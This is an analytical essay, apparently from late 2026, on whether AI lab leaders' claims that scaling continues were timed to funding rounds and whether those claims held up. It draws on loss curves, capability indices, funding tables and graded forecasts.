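Users got a modest improvement for the money. In OpenAI's own comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% of everyday queries and 63% of professional ones. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, asked his followers to compare unlabelled answers from GPT-4.5 and an older model to five prompts. Most of them preferred the older model's answers on four. GPT-4.5 did do better on a test of short factual questions, answering 62.5% correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model, solved 61% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared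 with 38% for GPT-4.5. In April OpenAI said it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers in July.

This supports much of what Marcus said about usefulness. OpenAI's own prices and plans showed that bigger pretraining runs were no longer the best way to spend the next dollar. Marcus's claim that Orion fell short of the scaling laws has much weaker support. It conflicts with Mark Chen's statement that the model matched OpenAI's projection, and the loss figures are private.

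The comparison with earlier models also made Orion look worse than it was. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 60 times the training compute of GPT-3, while Karpathy estimated that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much as GPT-4. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 60-fold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by about 19%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. Even if the scaling law held perfectly, GPT-4.5 should have improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 did on GPT-3.

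That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's staff knew how much compute they had used and were still disappointed. Either they had hoped for more than the scaling law predicted, or error fell as expected but the model's useful abilities improved less than they had counted on. Both possibilities count against reading (b) but not against reading (a). Marcus wrote that "the death of pure scaling is not the death of AI", so he did not dispute the weakest form of (c).

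### Can the reports and the post both be true?

The reports and Altman's post can both be right if he meant progress in general. The reports were about what OpenAI and its rivals were getting from larger pretraining runs, and GPT-4.5 largely confirmed them. The gains in o3, which supported Altman's claim, came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Hu and Tong had described both developments three days before his post, in an article mostly about how labs were turning to reasoning techniques because bigger models had disappointed them.

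Altman's reply mentioned neither half. If Bloomberg's sources were right, OpenAI had known since late summer that Orion was weak at unfamiliar coding questions, so he presumably knew that the reports were accurate. He could have written that larger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains than hoped but reasoning models were improving fast. That would have been almost as encouraging and would have told readers what was going on. Instead, the post looked like a denial of the Orion reports, and anyone who read it that way came away with a false belief about OpenAI's next model.

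The omission mattered to investors because the two kinds of scaling need different infrastructure. Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, told Reuters that the shift would move the industry from massive pretraining clusters towards distributed data centres that answer users' queries. Someone financing a giant training cluster would have wanted to know which kind of scaling had no wall.

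In Altman's defence, anyone could use o1, and he had already said publicly that GPT-5 wasn't coming that year. A professional investor who was misled by the four-word post had done little research. The post was misleading about the model that had prompted the question, though it was true in the sense that turned out to matter most.

The post was vague enough to suit Altman whether or not he was sincere, so his later behaviour is more informative. In early January he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. Rumours then spread that the company had already done so, and on 20 January he told his followers to cut their expectations "100x", as Nolan reported. The talks about a $40 billion round became public ten days later. A leader who wanted only the highest possible expectations would have let the rumours spread. But even a calculating founder had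 good reason to deny them, because investors in that round could have quickly found out that OpenAI had no such system.

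## Do the claims cluster around funding rounds?

A single post like "there is no wall" is weak evidence of motive, but a pattern across many claims might be stronger evidence. The charge is that shortly before a funding round, lab leaders make more frequent or stronger claims that scaling continues.

Testing whether bold claims cluster around funding rounds requires comparing the number made before rounds with the number made when no round was near. The frequency and strength of claims also need separate measures, because a leader who gives ten interviews during a product launch will make more claims that month even if none is bolder than usual.

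### What each side asserts

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test. Belsunces Gonçalves remarks that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) follow funding cycles, but offers no measurements. In the newsletter piece *AGI Timelines Are All Over the Map*, amrithk goes further and says that Altman's predictions "align perfectly with funding rounds, talent recruiting, and competitive positioning moments". The piece gives no dates, and because a lab is always recruiting and competing, almost any prediction would fit that description.

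Some claims do fall close to funding rounds. In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, nine days before OpenAI closed its $6.6 billion round.

In October 2024, while Anthropic was in talks with investors, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the cures and prosperity that powerful AI could bring. People who defend the labs usually respond to the accusation that warnings about AI's dangers are a sales pitch. The essay is decent evidence against that accusation, because if the warnings were a sales pitch, they should peak while a lab is raising money. It doesn't help against the charge that labs raise money by saying that scaling continues, because Amodei also wrote in it that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

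A better counterexample comes from January 2025, when Altman asked his followers to cut their expectations, ten days before talks about a $40 billion round became public. Fortune (2025) reported that Noam Brown had complained a few days earlier about "vague AI hype" and said that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

Several projects list AI leaders' claims, but they weren't designed to test whether the claims cluster around funding rounds. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, collects broken promises and inconsistent statements, so it leaves out what the same leaders said consistently. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a small anonymous project, displays 56 predictions alongside 37 events but scores only whether the predictions came true.

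### How many days are near a round?

Suppose a lab closes six rounds in three years, and a claim counts as near a round if it comes within 60 days before or after the round closes. Each round then covers 121 days, including the closing day. If the windows don't overlap, they cover 726 of the 1,095 days, or about 66%, so a claim made on a random day will probably fall near a round.

If a leader made ten claims on random days, seven or more would fall near a funding round 54% of the time, and nine or more about 10% of the time. If the windows extended 90 days on either side of each round, they would cover 99% of all days, so almost any claim would fall near a round.

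Since the charge is about claims made *before* a round, it's fairer to count only the 60 days before each close. These windows cover 33% of the days in the example. Seven or more of the ten claims would fall in them by chance only about 2% of the time, so a result like that would need another explanation.

Rounds have recently come even faster than in the example. Garfinkle (2025), in *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months*, describes people in the industry asking, "Wait—they raised another round?" Anthropic closed four private rounds and an IPO between January 2025 and November 2026. In that period, 77% of days were within 60 days of one of these events, and 44% were in the 60 days before one. The 77% figure would be even higher if it counted staff share sales and investments by suppliers.

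### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The table below lists eight private funding rounds with well-known claims by the same lab or its leader, made between a month before talks were reported and about a month after the round closed. The claims were chosen for their prominence, with the funding dates already known. The table leaves out claims from outside these periods, so it can't show whether leaders said less at other times.

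| Lab | Talks first reported | Closed or announced | Sum | Valuation | Claims in the same months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2025 | 3 March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Amodei, January: more confident than ever that powerful AI is two to three years away. March: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months |
| OpenAI | January 2025 | 31 March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | Altman, January: OpenAI knows how to build AGI. February: more spending brings "continuous and predictable gains" |
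| xAI | April 2025 | 1 July 2025 | $10 billion, half of it debt | Not announced | Musk, July: Grok will discover useful new technologies by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Amodei, July: AI is improving exponentially |
| xAI | November 2025 | 6 January 2026 | $20 billion | About $230 billion, by press reports | Musk, December, to staff: xAI could reach AGI in 2026 |
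| Anthropic | January 2026 | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Amodei, January: a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. February: "near the end of the exponential" |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Altman, February: early superintelligence may be a couple of years away |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Anthropic, April: Mythos beats all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws |

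The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) and Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* (2026) list the sums OpenAI and Anthropic raised. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion later, in November 2026.

Every row contains a strong claim because the rows were selected that way. The order of events within each row is more informative. Amodei's forecast about code, which Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) dates to March 2025, came a week after Anthropic's round closed. Anthropic predicted in the same month that powerful AI would emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027". Someone who exaggerated only to close that round would have made these risky claims before it closed.

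Leaders also made strong claims in months with less funding news. In May 2025, two months before reports of Anthropic's next round, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In June, ten weeks after OpenAI's $40 billion round closed, Altman wrote in an essay that "the takeoff has started". But OpenAI reportedly collected another $8.3 billion of that round around the start of August, which was within 60 days of the essay. Whether the claims cluster therefore depends on which funding dates are counted, and choosing those dates after reading the claims can produce almost any answer.

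Claim dates can also mislead. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported on 28 March 2025 that Altman saw AGI "coming into view". A search for claims made before funding rounds would find this report three days before OpenAI's round closed, but the phrase comes from an essay Altman published in early February.

Claims have also grown stronger over time, while rounds have become larger and more frequent. In 2024 Altman spoke of a "few thousand days", which pointed to roughly the early 2030s, and in February 2026 he was talking about 2028. Unless a comparison accounts for both trends, it will show bold claims near big rounds even if neither affected the other.

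### OpenAI's $122 billion round

The press reported talks in mid-December 2025, and the round closed on 31 March 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that most of the financing had been "in the works for months". So anything Altman said that winter came during negotiations.

On 19 February, at a summit in New Delhi, Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. This was among his strongest dated claims, and it came 40 days before the funding round closed, as we would expect if such claims cluster around rounds.

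But while the talks were going on, Altman also told developers at a public meeting in January that OpenAI had "screwed up" the quality of GPT-5.2's writing. That is only slight evidence against constant salesmanship, because the admission did little to lower OpenAI's value. Peterson estimates that most of that value could lie more than ten years away, so it would fall a lot only if people doubted the models of 2030, not because one current model writes badly.

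OpenAI made its plainest claim in the funding announcement itself. OpenAI (2026) wrote, "More compute drives more intelligent models," and added that these lead to better products, more revenue and then more investment. This states reading (b), that compute brings abilities users notice, as a fact. The claim couldn't have persuaded the investors in that round, who had already committed their money. Funding announcements always appear on the day of a round, so any timing study that counted them would find clustering automatically.

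The announcement could still influence later buyers. OpenAI had raised more than $3 billion of the total from individuals through banks, which it had never done before, and several ARK investment funds were about to include its shares. Unlike Nvidia, these buyers have to rely mainly on what the company says in public.

OpenAI still had a financial reason to sound optimistic after the round closed on 31 March. Bloomberg reported that $35 billion from Amazon depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. So even if money were behind all of Altman's claims, they might have continued unchanged after the close, and simply comparing the weeks before and after would not have revealed the motive.

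### Anthropic's Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 54 days after its February round and 51 days before the next one. A 60-day window counts the announcement as near both rounds, even though it fell almost midway between them. Anthropic didn't fully control the timing, because Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*).

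Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, but gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The announcement also claimed that AI's abilities were "likely to advance substantially over just the next few months".

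Eight days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported that investors were offering to invest at more than double Anthropic's February valuation and that the company had so far resisted. By the end of April it was considering offers that valued it at over $900 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026). Anthropic announced the $65 billion round on 28 May.

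In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus describes the announcement as part of a familiar routine of "scare, hype, release" and points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply afterward. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the people behind that decision. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, which might suggest sincere caution, but it set up a for-profit arm to attract investors a month later.

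Revenue growth can explain the leap without Mythos. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) puts the company's run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $14 billion at the February round. The company said on 6 April that this figure had passed $30 billion, and Anthropic (2026) put it above $47 billion in May. Mythos wasn't on general sale, so customers were paying for older models.

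| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Mid-April, offers | About $800 billion | $30 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

The rise in valuation isn't evidence that hype worked, because investors paid less for each dollar of revenue after the announcement than before it. Mythos may still have helped, since the ratio of valuation to revenue usually falls as a company grows and might have fallen further without it.

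#### Was the claim exaggerated?

Independent tests support the claim that Mythos was a large advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulation had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected system.

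Mozilla had similar results with real software. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026).

Other security specialists were less impressed. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, got a well-written report of about twenty bugs with barely any false positives. But in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", because earlier AI tools had led to more fixes. He acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find.

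The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cites a test in which all eight older models found one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. That makes the discovery look less special, but a flaw is easier to find once somebody has shown that it exists. The test also doesn't explain the gap in the British tests, where Mythos had to carry out a long attack as well as spot weaknesses.

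Anthropic's figures for how serious the flaws were have held up less well. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the company's public ledger about five months after the launch. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Only 202 of 26,153 findings were marked as fixed, mostly because people can check and repair flaws only slowly, so the low number doesn't mean the rest were false.

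The claim that the model was too dangerous to release is harder to judge. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for such models. Six days later, on the day it announced its funding, it promised a wide release within weeks. It filed confidentially for its IPO on 1 June (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*) and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

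The public version of Anthropic's model refuses cybersecurity tasks and passes them to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Selling the model without the abilities Anthropic had warned about is consistent with the warning, though Marcus takes the release as proof that the danger was overstated. Anthropic also delivered the general ability it had promised. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that the new models topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, and several coding tests.

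The warning about rapid progress also held up quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the British institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. GPT-5.5 catching up so soon makes Mythos look less unique, but Anthropic had said this would happen.

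Anthropic exaggerated how serious many of the flaws were, but the central claim was sound. The timing of the April announcement is weak evidence of a fundraising plan. The 28 May promise fits such a plan better because it became public just before the IPO filing, although the new investors had already agreed on their price.

### Did the model bring the money, or the money the claim?

A strong new model can prompt both a claim that scaling continues and a funding round. The early offers that Anthropic resisted fit this explanation, because investors approached the company before it had agreed to raise money.

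A new model can also create a need for money. The Next Web's *Anthropic is considering a funding round* argued that Anthropic's existing compute commitments couldn't support Mythos at scale, and that a round would let it buy more compute. Anthropic may therefore also have limited the release because it lacked the chips to offer Mythos to everyone. If so, holding the model back cost less revenue than it seemed to, and safety was a more attractive explanation than a shortage.

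Technical news probably explains much of the optimism of early 2025. OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o3 in December, and within weeks Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis all sounded more confident. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which was not raising money from investors.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the companies with the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other and neither is independent evidence for the other. The paper adds that a company may spend heavily because it fears falling behind a rival, even if it isn't convinced that transformative AI is close.

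### A study that could separate the explanations

A proper study would need to fix its search rules before anyone looked at the funding dates. For example, it could cover every public interview, speech, essay and social media post by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over three years, including those with no mention of future progress. Researchers would date each claim to when the leader first made it, using the recording date for interviews where possible. They would analyse funding announcements separately.

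Other people would then rate the claims without knowing when they were made. They would read short passages with dates, model names and sums of money removed, and score each one for how much progress it predicts, how soon and how confidently. They would also record which of the four readings it fits, since a leader might respond to pressure by getting vaguer instead of bolder. At least two people should rate every passage, and if they often disagreed, the scale would need revising before anyone used the results.

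The funding dates are harder to get. A leader's motive begins when the company decides to raise money, which may be months before the press reports it, and largely ends for that round when investors agree to a price. Prospectuses, court documents and interviews with investors could supply some of these dates. If there is only a press report, the researchers could treat its date as the latest possible start and check whether the answer changes if talks began one, two or three months earlier.

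They would also need the dates of model releases and, ideally, of the internal tests that first showed how good each model was. They could then compare weeks with similar technical news but different funding needs. If leaders exaggerate to raise money, the ratings should rise once a company decides to seek funding and fall after investors agree on a price.

Before testing whether the clustering is due to chance, the researchers would have to remove the long-term rise in optimism from the data. They could then shift the whole funding calendar by a random number of weeks, keeping the gaps between rounds the same, and repeat the comparison thousands of times. If the real calendar produced no stronger pattern than most of the shifted ones, the apparent clustering could easily be due to chance.

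The study would need many claims to detect clustering. Suppose the 60 days before rounds make up a third of the calendar, and leaders make claims 50% more often on those days than on others. About 43% of claims would then fall in these windows instead of 33%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 200 independent claims. Five interviews on the same press tour aren't independent, so a sample that includes them would have to be larger. There have also been only about a dozen large rounds, so one unusual round could distort the result.

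Even a clear pattern wouldn't show what a leader privately believed. If Altman's claims grew bolder whenever OpenAI was raising money, he might have been exaggerating, or he might have chosen those weeks to say things he believed all year.

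## Have the leaders' claims run ahead of what was delivered?

Whether a leader's claim was right depends on what happened, not on when or why the leader made it. By December 2026 there is enough evidence to check most of what lab leaders said after November 2024.

Each of the four readings needs its own rule. Reading (a), that pretraining error still follows the fitted law, passes if error fell about as much as the law predicts for the compute a lab added. Reading (b) passes if the extra compute itself produced abilities that users notice. Reading (c) is the easiest to pass, because it only requires labs to keep beating the records on existing tests, with less than a year between records. Reading (d) passes if the named ability, in the ordinary sense of the words, arrived by the named date. A forecast that comes true after its deadline counts as late, and one that no outcome could have contradicted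 gets no grade.

### Did prediction error keep falling?

Outsiders couldn't check reading (a) for most of this period because the labs kept their loss figures private. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that labs should compare their losses and use them to set shared safety standards. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later.

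OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

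Pretraining loss fell very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. They show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

During part of the slow stretch, lab leaders were insisting that nothing had slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little GPT-4 differed from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So when Jensen Huang said in November 2024 that pretraining scaling was intact and continuing, the models behind OpenAI's main products had hardly improved at prediction for more than a year, and they hardly improved for another year. Anthropic's curve was also flat then. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and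 February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Its loss then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, and an unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November. Each lab uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

Sebastian Raschka, an independent AI researcher, took OpenAI's figures as confirmation of what he had been saying for a year. In Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, he called pretraining boring but still productive. He also said he would love to see the same results plotted against training compute instead of dates. Reading (a) can't be graded properly without that plot. On a plot against dates, a flat stretch could mean that the scaling law had failed or that the labs weren't putting much more compute into pretraining, and a steep stretch could come from better data.

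One rough check is possible. By Andrej Karpathy's estimate, GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and OpenAI's figures show its loss falling from about 0.91 to 0.876. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling-law paper, ten times the compute should cut the reducible error by 11%. The two models fit that exactly if the loss has a floor of about 0.60:

(0.91 − 0.60) × 0.891 ≈ 0.276 = 0.876 − 0.60

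A floor of 0.60 is plausible, since OpenAI's best model is still well above it. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the real floor for this sample of code, and a floor of 0.30 would mean the extra compute cut reducible error by only about 6%. The result is compatible with both Mark Chen's statement that GPT-4.5 matched OpenAI's projection and Gary Marcus's view that the model fell short.

The measurements may be slightly inaccurate. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's whole shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI admits that the test sample is small.

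The evidence therefore neither refutes nor confirms reading (a). Loss kept falling, eventually very fast, but the published figures don't show how much compute each step took.

### How much of the progress came from compute?

In Altman's version of reading (b), a lab could spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains. The evidence that fits this claim least well comes from Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws as first author of the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

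Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. On that estimate, most of the 2026 Claude models used at most five times as much compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, five times the compute cuts reducible error by only about 8%. If Karpathy was right about GPT-4.5, most of these Claude models also used less than half as much compute as it did. The leading ones were still far better than GPT-4.5.

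Kaplan's essay compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from 机器之心 and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
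| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Anthropic's three Sonnet models with the same loss scored 130, then 133, then 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do but no maximum, because reinforcement learning can add so much afterwards.

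Scaling is also "predictable" only in a limited sense. A lab may be able to forecast its next model's loss quite well, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked about OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Estimates of how fast algorithms have improved vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency rose about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run in November 2026 would have achieved as much as one with 36 times the compute in November 2024. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a much smaller figure, based on training small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and better model design the same effect as using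 3.7 times. Together, these gains multiply to about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

Model size may explain part of the gap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, at most a ten-millionth of the limit Kaplan mentions. If an algorithm helps only at large scale, it's hard to attribute the gain to either the algorithm or the compute, because neither would have produced it alone.

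Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, a lab with ten times the chips and the same researchers would progress 2.8 times as fast. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research work, but Tadepalli argues that the figure drops below half once the growth in research compute is counted.

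The disclosure about 10^26 operations covers only "most" models, so the largest could have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). It also leaves out the compute that customers use when a model answers. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that this compute has probably helped speed up progress in general capabilities.

Reading (b) was partly right. Labs with more compute did make better models, partly because they could run more experiments and let models reason for longer. But Altman told a simpler story, that more compute makes models more intelligent, and OpenAI repeated it in its March 2026 funding announcement. An investor who took this to mean that larger training runs were the main cause of progress would have been wrong for most of the two years after "there is no wall".

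### Did progress as a whole continue?

Reading (c) passes easily. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

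Broader measures also rose, and faster than before. METR estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes an update in which the length doubled about every three and a half months for recent models, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

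Progress may have sped up again since. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

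Gregory Lewis raised a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, arguing that none of these measures has a natural unit. Going from 130 to 140 on an index needn't be the same amount of progress as going from 170 to 180, and two measures that appear to accelerate together may share the same flaw. This is a good reason to be careful with "twice as fast". It doesn't affect whether progress continued, because 97.6% is more than 5% on any scale. But it does count against Amodei's description of AI's cognitive abilities as rising in a "smooth, unyielding" way, because whether the rise was smooth depends on the scale used.

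The gains were also concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, all three of which rely heavily on those fields. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual coding problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

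In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The leaders who said that progress would continue were right, and if anything they were too cautious about mathematics, but progress has been slower in work that needs judgement, which includes a lot of what people are paid to do.

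### What happened to the dated forecasts?

Five of the best-known forecasts from the period turned out as follows.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Models beat people at some tasks and were poor at others | Missed, and at least 11 months late |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents might "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Companies began using agents, mainly for coding | Too hedged to grade |
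| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Anthropic reported over 90% for its own code in September 2026 | Missed in general, and up to a year late at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Extraordinary results in mathematics, weaker judgement | Still open |
| OpenAI, late 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones in 2028 and beyond | End of 2026 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Too cautious by more than a year |

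Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, graded Musk's forecast "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. By 2025 Musk had moved the date, saying that digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure". That deadline is less than four weeks away, and given METR's results on judgement, the forecast is very unlikely to come true.

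Amodei's forecast about code was more precise, though it left open whose code counted. Taylor graded it "false in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure, since a short script can produce millions of useless ones. A better test would be the code that large companies adopt. Later public estimates at major companies were around 25% to 30%, far below the 90% Amodei forecast, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), an online record of failed forecasts.

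The forecast did come true at Anthropic, though late. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) cites the company's prospectus, which gives a figure of "over 90%" for September 2026. Amodei had told Patel in February that Anthropic had already reached 90%, so the delay may have been only a few months. But Anthropic's engineers build the tool and have every reason to use it, so the company is a poor guide to everyone else. Amodei also predicted that AI would write essentially all code within twelve months. Even at Anthropic, "over 90%" six months after that deadline falls slightly short of his prediction.

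He came closer with an earlier forecast. In November 2024 he guessed that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, would rise from about 50% to 90% within a year. A year later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81%. The forecast counts as a miss under the rule, though the score rose by roughly three quarters of the predicted gain.

Keenable counts two missed forecasts by Altman but warns that a forecast containing the word "might", as his forecast about agents does, can't be tested as cleanly as a dated robotaxi launch. Coding agents did become common in 2025, so a generous reader could call the agent forecast correct, but a reader who expected software to work alongside human staff in an ordinary office would have been disappointed.

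OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, by contrast, was too modest. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI also published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Both results are bigger than the very small discoveries OpenAI had forecast. OpenAI had allowed for being wrong, and results in mathematics don't mean that AI is making discoveries of the same size in biology or physics. Still, the company published this forecast only weeks before the press reported talks about its $122 billion round, so it doesn't always exaggerate when it needs money.

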